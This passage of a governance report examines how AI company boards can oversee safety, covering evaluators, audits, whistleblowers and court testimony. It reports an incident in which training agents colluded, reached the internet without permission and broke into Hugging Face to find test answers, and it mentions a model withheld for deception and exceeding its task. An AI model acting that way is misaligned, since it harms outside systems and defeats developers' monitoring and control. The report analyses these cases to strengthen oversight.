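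Attendance figures don't show whether training works. A board could find out by asking its members to find a known error in an old paper before the course, and in a similar paper afterwards. Some directors would dislike being tested, but the test would measure the ability that APRA wants boards to have.

Training won't teach most directors to judge a method, so a board without an expert member needs an adviser. Shapira and Nili found that boards can become complacent about a subject once a consultant's project ends. A standing adviser avoids this by attending reviews throughout the year and following up on earlier answers. The board should choose and pay the adviser itself, so that managers can't dismiss the adviser for asking an awkward question.

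Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on experts, and directors may be tempted to obtain a favourable opinion and stop there. Advisers have no vote, so a director still has to understand an adviser's objection well enough to press it.

### Using AI to read the board papers

Many directors now use AI to help with board work. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* found that 82% of 104 US public-company directors surveyed had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months. About 30% had used it to summarise board papers. OnBoard (2026), which sells board software, put use at 92%. In PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, only 40% of directors reported using AI in their oversight role, a description that may exclude uses such as looking up a term. In Deloitte's survey, 71% of respondents were unsure whether their companies'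 directors had used AI for meetings.

AI tools are well suited to teaching the terms, since directors can ask what a red team is as often as they need to without embarrassment. They can also help directors question a result. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director who asks an AI tool to argue against every acquisition the company considers. A director could do the same with a proposal to release a model and take the best objections to the meeting.

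An experiment at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton suggests that AI can do more than this. According to Stern's *Aye robot*, researchers gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and one made up of chatbots. INSEAD's *Can AI boards outperform human ones* reports that the AI board did significantly better on decision quality and use of evidence, while the human boards lost focus and overlooked data. However, every board in the experiment received the same material, and managers may leave something important out of a real board's papers.

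AI could make that problem worse. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), a theoretical study, argues that chief executives who can get analysis from AI may depend less on their directors' expertise, which changes their incentives to share information with the board. If they shared less, board papers would contain less information, even though directors would have better tools for reading them.

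Leaks of confidential board materials are a more immediate risk. In the Corporate Board Member survey, 49% of directors had heard of board members using consumer AI tools for board work, and 54% said their company had no guidance on this. Yet 96% knew of no case of board materials being entered into an unapproved tool. Both answers could be true, but a company without rules or monitoring would have trouble detecting such a case. An AI developer's board papers may include details of weak safeguards that would help an attacker.

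Directors may also trust the tools too much. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* cites a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives trusted business advice from AI more than advice from colleagues or friends. If every director uses the same tool, they may all ask the same questions and overlook the same warning. A summary can also omit the most important caveat, such as the assumption behind Heron's figure of 3 in 1,000.

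If the directors of an AI developer ask its model, Heron, to summarise Heron's own safety report, the system under review influences what its reviewers see. A competitor's model would avoid that conflict, but using it could require sending the competitor a list of Heron's weaknesses. The company could instead run a model with public weights on its own computers, though the summary might be worse. Whichever model they use, directors should read the staff's objections and the missed targets themselves before asking the AI about them.

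## Who can check what management tells the board?

An expert director, or an AI tool that reads the board papers, still depends on what managers supply. At Heron's developer, the testing team chose the attacks on the two safeguards, counted the successes and wrote the paragraph giving the residual risk as 3 in 1,000. If the team never checked whether the safeguards fail independently, nobody else in the company has a particular reason to notice. Even honest testers can make this mistake, because people tend to believe in a test they have worked on for months, and their managers may already have promised a launch date.

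Assurance is a check of management's report by someone who didn't write it. Boards can get it from the writers' colleagues inside the company, outside evaluators, employees who disagree with their managers, or staff who work for the directors. Its value depends on who pays the people doing the check, what they can see, who receives their findings, and who can edit the findings first.

### Risk functions and internal auditors

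Banks divide internal checks between two groups. A risk function, under the chief risk officer, monitors the teams that take risks. Internal auditors check whether the bank's risk management as a whole works, including the risk function, and report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied this division to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Research and product teams would manage the risks of their own models, risk and compliance staff would advise and challenge them, and internal auditors would check both. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that auditors could find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that auditors cost money and slow work down, that their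 value depends on the individual auditors, and that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits he expected.

An auditor at Heron's developer who couldn't build a filter could still ask for the records of the test that checked whether the safeguards fail independently. If there are none, the figure of 3 in 1,000 has no support, and the auditor should tell the board so directly. But judging how good the test was takes machine-learning skills that an ordinary audit team probably lacks.

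Anthropic's policy contains parts of this design. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out the policy, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of possible breaches, much as a risk function would. But the officer also interprets the policy and approves the Risk Reports with the chief executive, so one person helps both make the decisions and check them. Anthropic also commits to regular internal reviews of how it follows the policy, but does not specify who does them or whether directors receive the results.

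OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require the company's board to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors. Internal auditors could report to this committee. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation by September that the committee existed.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, the company lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six-person team had company equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent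 chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions.

Outsiders had already identified faults with less access. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's first big test under the new arrangement was to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that sentence with the private version of the same report. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor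 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions are accurate, but they would give a director different impressions. Anthropic's directors receive the private version, so they could have found the estimate themselves, but only by reading far into a very long report. The estimate also matters under Anthropic's policy. If the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research, Anthropic's models cross a capability threshold. Anthropic must then get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers those models and omits important passages from its public version.

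Directors could learn more from METR's work than the public did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

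Redactions had been a much smaller problem in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access may give evaluators more material that a company wants to keep private. A board doesn't have to accept these redactions, because directors are allowed to see the company's secrets. Anthropic's directors should therefore ask METR for the unredacted text.

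### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

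METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

The companies METR assesses also give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure use, and METR uses these for its research as well as its evaluations. An evaluator that wants to keep such access has a reason to soften its criticism.

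Gyges's point about authority weakens the comparison with bank supervisors more than it reduces METR's usefulness to a board. Directors already have the authority to question or remove managers, but they lack knowledge. They could protect METR by requiring managers to get the board's consent before ending METR's access. Social ties are harder to deal with, though a board could at least ask for a list of them and use a second evaluator for the most important questions.

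A second evaluator can check the first only if it can repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but on narrower terms. A board paper that mentions "independent evaluation" should therefore name the evaluator and state what it was able to see.

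### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes very different assignments for METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, and will choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Directors would do better to treat Goodfire's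 findings as engineering advice than as assurance.

Apollo's assignment is closer to what a board needs. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Directors could compare each result with the matching claim in a safety case. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

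Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* answers most of the questions a director would ask about independence. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

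The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This helps OpenAI's directors, who can see results on internal models that the public can't.

The restrictions on talking to staff are more worrying. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm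 something.

Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer knows that nobody tested whether the safeguards fail independently. Under rules like these, if the engineer was not on the approved list, they could not tell an assessor without the company finding out, and would probably keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The confirmation rule also has a sensible purpose, because an offhand remark may be wrong. But the rule restricts only what Apollo publishes, so a board committee could ask to hear unconfirmed remarks too, provided the assessor labels them as unconfirmed.

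Directors also need the findings promptly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but the committee should be told when managers are, or it may not find out until after the next release.

### Outside reviews can arrive after the board's

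Anthropic has a separate procedure for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can request a review of all or part of a report. Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, but the LTBT must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead, and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Individual reviewers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there, which would rule out some of the ties that worry Gyges, but not friendships or a shared office.

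The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They assess whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds up, how Anthropic could lower the risk, and whether the public version leaves out too much. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. In principle, this is a stronger check than an ordinary consultant's report, because the executives whose report is under review can't choose a sympathetic reviewer on their own.

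The timing weakens outside review as a check on management. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Even if the reviewers meet their deadline, their opinion may reach directors up to 37 days after management's report. If the board meets before then, it has the internal comments and perhaps some informal outside feedback, but no completed outside review. The two executives will also have already made their decision.

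Anthropic says it will work towards completing outside reviews before the board and trustees start theirs, and may later require this. Until then, directors could discuss urgent matters when the report arrives and leave their overall judgement for a second session after the outside review.

Thorough reviews may also take longer than 30 days, so a board that wants thorough answers has to allow time for questions. METR's review of one section of the February 2026 Risk Report, which predated these rules, is dated May 8. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

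### Employees who disagree with managers

Employees often know about a weakness before any auditor or evaluator does. At Anthropic, someone who suspects a breach of the safety policy can report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work for that officer. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. The company has promised not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see each full Risk Report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

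These channels work best for reporting broken rules. A tester who thinks Heron's figure of 3 in 1,000 should be 30 in 1,000 isn't accusing anyone of breaking a rule, so the objection may not seem to belong there. Directors can hear such disagreements by meeting the heads of testing and security at least once a year without the chief executive present.

Employees decide whether to use any reporting channel partly based on what they think will happen to them. Suppose Heron's developer fires a tester for showing confidential test records to an outside evaluator. The company says the tester broke its rules on sensitive information and the firing was unrelated to safety concerns. The tester says that answering the evaluator's questions was part of the job, and that the records showed a weakness in the filter.

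These two statements aren't enough to establish who was right, and both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. But how colleagues react may affect what the board learns as much as the facts of the case do. Most of them will never see the evidence and know only that a tester talked to an evaluator and then lost the job, so some may say less even if the company's account is entirely correct.

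With clear rules about what they may tell an evaluator, staff wouldn't have to guess, and the company could still punish real leaks. OpenAI's November terms set such rules, but they are strict, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

A board could add a narrow protection by requiring managers to tell the chair of its safety committee before they dismiss anyone who tests models or safeguards. Managers would still decide the case, since discipline is their job. But the chair could ask the employee whether there was a safety concern the directors had not heard, and have an outside lawyer review the file.

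### Who works for the committee?

Directors who receive an assessor's unredacted findings or an employee's warning still need time to follow them up, and the SSC's members are part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had anyone whose job was to support their oversight, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The company must provide the foundation with staff and resources at no cost. The contract for this support is not public, so the committee may have more help than outsiders can see.

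The campaign also quoted court testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The campaign sees this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the foundation's duty to oversee the company. That reading may be too harsh, since Taylor was asked about research, not oversight. A committee can oversee safety without its own researchers, but it needs someone to read the full reports, keep track of what managers promised and call the testers when a number looks odd.

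Hiring even one full-time analyst would make a large difference. At 1,800 hours a year, the analyst would put in more time than seven typical public-company directors combined spend on all their board work. The analyst could also pick out the questions that most need the attention of the SSC's technical members.

The committee should choose the analyst, set the analyst's pay and decide on any dismissal. If OpenAI lent the SSC someone from its safety team, that person would know the systems well but might expect to return to the same managers a year later.

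| Source of assurance | Who pays | What they can see | Who receives the findings | Who can limit the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors in Schuett's design | The company | Records and staff across the company | The board | Nobody in management, if the auditors are truly independent |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's funders; AI companies supply access and tokens | Internal systems, with employee-like access | The public | Anthropic can require redactions |
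| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, tests and records | The SSC in full, the public in part | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing public on internal-only models |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Not specified in the policy | The nearly complete report, plus answers to questions | Usually the public | Reviewers must leave out confidential information |
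| Anthropic employees who report breaches | The company | Their own area of work | The officer in charge or another executive, with quarterly updates to the board | Whoever writes the update |
| A committee's own analyst | The company, ideally from a budget the committee controls | Whatever the committee can demand | The committee | The committee |

### What a second opinion cannot fix

Most of the outside checks exist because the companies agreed to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the companies still negotiate the terms, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.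 A board can do most about the influence of the findings, for example by refusing to approve a release until managers have answered each of the evaluator's main criticisms in writing.

Several reports can also agree because they all rely on the same faulty record. If Heron's testers logged some successful attacks as failures, an outside evaluator who works from the same logs will repeat the error, and so will an auditor who checks the evaluator's arithmetic. Directors should ask whether anyone collected new data before they rely on that agreement.

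Directors who can't follow management's report may not be able to weigh a review of it either. In METR's November assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. A board that receives two long, uncertain documents may just choose the one written by the people it knows better, usually the managers.

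To make the comparison easier, directors could ask managers and the evaluator to write a joint page listing the claims they dispute, each side's evidence, and how the decision would change if the other side were right. For Heron, the page might need only one entry, about whether the safeguards fail independently. If the directors can't follow that entry, they need a colleague or adviser to explain it before they commission a third report.

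## Has board review changed what AI companies did?

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, where a lawsuit and a serious security incident revealed details that companies usually keep private. OpenAI's directors have delayed some models, but it is much less clear whether the delays made those models safer, or what part the directors played in the company's biggest safety decisions of 2026.

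### What OpenAI's directors knew before November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Former directors have testified that they acted because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). They complained that they could not rely on him for accurate information, and none of these reasons concerns the danger of a particular model.

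Their testimony came out in spring 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its biggest early donor, claimed that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. She had been cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

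Two senior insiders gave the former directors some support. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman did not always tell the truth, though she also said he had undermined her, which may have affected her view of him. Ilya Sutskever, a director who also worked at the company every day as its chief scientist, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote.

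Altman denied misleading anyone, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the Board," according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He spoke of misunderstandings, a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Both sides had reasons to favour their own version, since the former directors were defending a dismissal that had failed and Altman was defending his reputation.

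### Did models skip a safety review?

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's models before release. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one.

Molo asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, to assume this claim was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is useful guidance for directors, but it is not evidence that Altman did what Molo claimed.

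Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, also testified about the Deployment Safety Board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model in question presented a huge risk, but thought the company needed safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably". Her reasoning applies especially to directors. If they believe every model goes through a review, they will take hearing nothing about a model to mean that the review found no problems, even if the model skipped it.

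On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board or whether any model had skipped a review. The court did not have to decide either question, because the claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI had argued throughout that Musk's real purpose was to weaken a competitor to xAI, his AI company. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

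Employees protested the dismissal, Altman returned after five days, and McCauley and another independent director left the board. Campbell testified that she worried their replacements lacked similar safety experience. Using the board's strongest power left the directors with less influence than before. Dismissing a chief executive is also a poor response to doubts about one model, because it forces everyone in the company to take sides. A director who distrusts a single test result needs a smaller remedy, such as a delay.

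### Two formal delays

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed models, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified on May 12, 2026, about 20 months after taking the post. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

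This is the best public evidence that a board committee has changed what an AI company did. Kolter was under oath and had first-hand knowledge. But he was testifying for the defence about a committee he leads, so he had some reason to present it favourably. Even so, Not For Private Gain, whose members criticise OpenAI's restructuring, accepted his account and called it encouraging.

The testimony omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the delays. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, the committee's reasons, how long the delays lasted, or what staff did with the extra time. A delay could have been two days spent finishing a report or two months spent rebuilding a filter.

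The informal delays can also be explained in more than one way. Directors may keep asking for more data because they are diligent or because managers keep sending them incomplete papers. If the committee for Heron's developer had to ask every time whether the safeguards fail independently, the company's managers would not be learning from its good questions. Managers may likewise accept requests without complaint because they respect the committee or because the requests are easy to meet.

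Kolter also told the court that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. This is his opinion, though he is well placed to judge. He also said that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. The committee's part-time members have to follow all of that work through summaries and briefings.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day Kolter testified, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a message asking other agents for a missing file. Over the next two months, agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to find answers to a cybersecurity test. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

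The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin leaving each other messages | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this |
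| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that they need not stop the test |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | Security staff find a break-in, but the leaders responsible do not grasp that agents are communicating |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
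| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | OpenAI has not yet connected the attack to its models |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detects unusual activity, links it to the attack and discloses its role | Security staff, then Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI therefore had at least two warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, one about six weeks ahead and another two weeks ahead. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several. OpenAI acknowledged this in two documents published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account for general readers that they "should have".

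OpenAI's published accounts do not give the date when anyone first told the SSC. The earliest public reference to the committee's involvement is in the July 21 announcement, in which OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls. Briefings had therefore probably begun by then, a day or two after OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face. It is not known whether the committee had heard about the crash in early July, the alert in June or the unauthorised internet access in May.

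The committee then had a role in the investigation. On July 24 a spokesperson said that OpenAI was conducting its review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (SSC) (Fortune, 2026). Four days later the company promised to go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. In its August technical report, OpenAI confirmed that the investigation and the repairs had been "subject to review" through its safety governance processes. The report described what the two groups do but did not mention any question the SSC asked, finding it made or change it required.

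The outside investigation could not fill this gap because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Those days were the most important for understanding how the agents behaved, but the missed warnings came earlier. The public depends on OpenAI's own account to learn who knew about them. The company said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the problem.

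Overseeing that review puts the SSC in an awkward position. If somebody told its members about the early warnings, they are now judging their own response, and if not, they need to find out why, possibly from the same managers who decided what to send them. Either way, the committee would do better to give this part of the work to an outside lawyer or investigator who reports only to its members.

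### Would telling the committee have helped?

A directors' meeting in June might have prevented the attack, but only if someone had recognised something to report. The staff on call had judged that the test could continue, and the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand what the agents were doing. No manager appears to have clearly understood the danger and kept it from the board. At OpenAI, the warning signs seem to have been spread among teams that did not put them together, whereas at Boeing, employees' concerns stopped with middle managers.

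If a rule had required staff to tell the board whenever a model under test reached the internet without permission, and staff had followed it, the SSC's chair would have heard in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. Staff can observe such an event and report it without judging what it means. A rule to report "serious incidents" would not have solved the problem, because nobody had classified the events as serious.

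A board chair who heard that some agents had left notes for each other might still have dismissed it as a curiosity, as others apparently did. But even without understanding the technical details, the chair could have asked whether anyone was monitoring these models. OpenAI had invested heavily in software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that its newer version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

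The gap in monitoring arose because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes. If the SSC had kept a record of staff predictions about earlier models, it could have checked whether such underestimates were common.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes address much of what went wrong, but the published plan never requires staff to inform the SSC. An internal document may include that requirement, but OpenAI could easily publish it without helping an attacker.

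### Who decided on GPT-6 Astra?

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to tell how much the SSC influenced these decisions, because the company was under many other pressures. The attack was international news, and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. OpenAI's framework also required stronger safeguards because Astra might have reached the Critical level, and 394 employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition calling for restraint.

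The delays to Astra came after Kolter's testimony in May, so they can't be among the two he described. When OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra was safe enough to release, it wrote that "we" had delayed the model and that "we" believed its safeguards were sufficient. It didn't mention the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group.

The committee very probably reviewed Astra's release, since it oversees major releases. That review could have ranged from approving management's plan in an hour to demanding the restrictions on Astra's cybersecurity features. Outsiders can use Astra's detailed public test results to debate whether the release was wise, but those results don't show whether the directors did their job.

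### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The model had done poorly in tests of how well it followed people's intentions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) explained that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task.

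Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision. Kobie (2026), *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes her describing a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and ensuring it doesn't give up lazily when it meets an obstacle. This sounds like an engineering judgement by managers, but it is weak evidence of who decided, because a company would probably ask its head of safety systems to explain such a decision whoever had made it.

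Three accounts fit the public facts. Managers may have withdrawn the model on their own judgement and told the SSC afterwards. The SSC may have refused to approve it. Or managers may have withdrawn it because they expected the SSC to refuse. In this last case the committee would have changed the outcome without holding a vote, and its records might not show this.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the SSC on September 9, 19 days before the cancellation of a deceptive model. No published evidence connects his arrival with the cancellation, and poor test results are enough to explain the decision.

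Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but calls it "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not decide whether a dangerous product reaches the public. The SSC is OpenAI's partial answer, because its members are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits. That answer would be more convincing if OpenAI said whether the committee took part in the decision.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to outside researchers by November. If the SSC stopped GPT-6.1, it should have asked what had changed since. If managers stopped it on their own, they could also decide on their own that its successor was good enough, unless the SSC reviewed that release.

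### A letter to the committee

In October, three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the SSC a week after OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month. The researchers dispute this in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying they acted within the company's norms as they understood them.

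Whoever is right about the dismissals, the letter bears on what the SSC can know. Balesni writes that he had discussed an effort involving several AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable with board members and senior executives, so at least one researcher could reach directors directly. He also warns that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, the SSC may lose a source of information that managers' reports can't replace.

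The researchers asked OpenAI to carry out its promise to embed outside assessors and to set clear rules for staff who work with them. Under the terms announced in November, the SSC will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee may have pressed for this, but Altman had promised embedded evaluators in September, before the letter.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there is independent oversight. The request implies that they do not consider the SSC enough.

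### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

Kolter's testimony has no known equivalent at the other large developers. The reason may have more to do with court cases than with differences between the boards, since he spoke publicly only because of a lawsuit.

Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, saying their models had hacked real systems during testing. Not For Private Gain attributes those two cases to configuration mistakes involving an outside supplier and considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of the three. The public accounts focus on what the models did and do not establish when either company's directors heard about it or whether they asked for changes.

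Anthropic's directors receive the company's Risk Reports, so some of what they learned is known. They must have known about the eleven-month gap in the company's biological weapons filters by the time they read the August report. Knowing whether anyone told them in April, when Anthropic fixed the problem, would reveal more about how the company treats its board.

Microsoft shared responsibility for the Deployment Safety Board, but the reporting on the trial does not show what Microsoft's directors knew about the safety board's work. At Google, Microsoft and Meta, AI models are one part of a much larger business, so the full board may discuss a particular release only if it threatens the whole company.

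Companies also hold back models without any sign that directors forced them to. Kobie notes that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, and that in 2019 OpenAI initially withheld one of its early GPT models because it considered it too dangerous. OpenAI made that decision five years before the SSC existed. Managers can be cautious on their own, so a withheld model is weak evidence that a board committee works. Stronger evidence would be directors stopping a release that managers wanted, and Kolter's two formal delays may have been cases of this.

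### How to tell an effective committee from an idle one

A committee that says nothing in public may be settling problems before they become disputes, or it may be reading summaries and approving them. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI does not regularly publish the committee's decisions. Public failures are also biased evidence of how well board review works. The Hugging Face attack was widely reported, but if a director's question in 2025 prevented a similar attack, nobody outside the company would know.

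A few disclosures would make the difference visible:

| What a company could publish | What would suggest an effective committee | What would suggest an idle one |
|---|---|---|
| How many releases the committee reviewed, and how many it delayed or changed | Some changes, with reasons | No changes over many releases |
| What staff did during each delay | A new test, a repaired safeguard or a different decision | The same evidence and the same decision, later |
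| When directors received the papers | Before managers had fixed the launch date | The night before launch |
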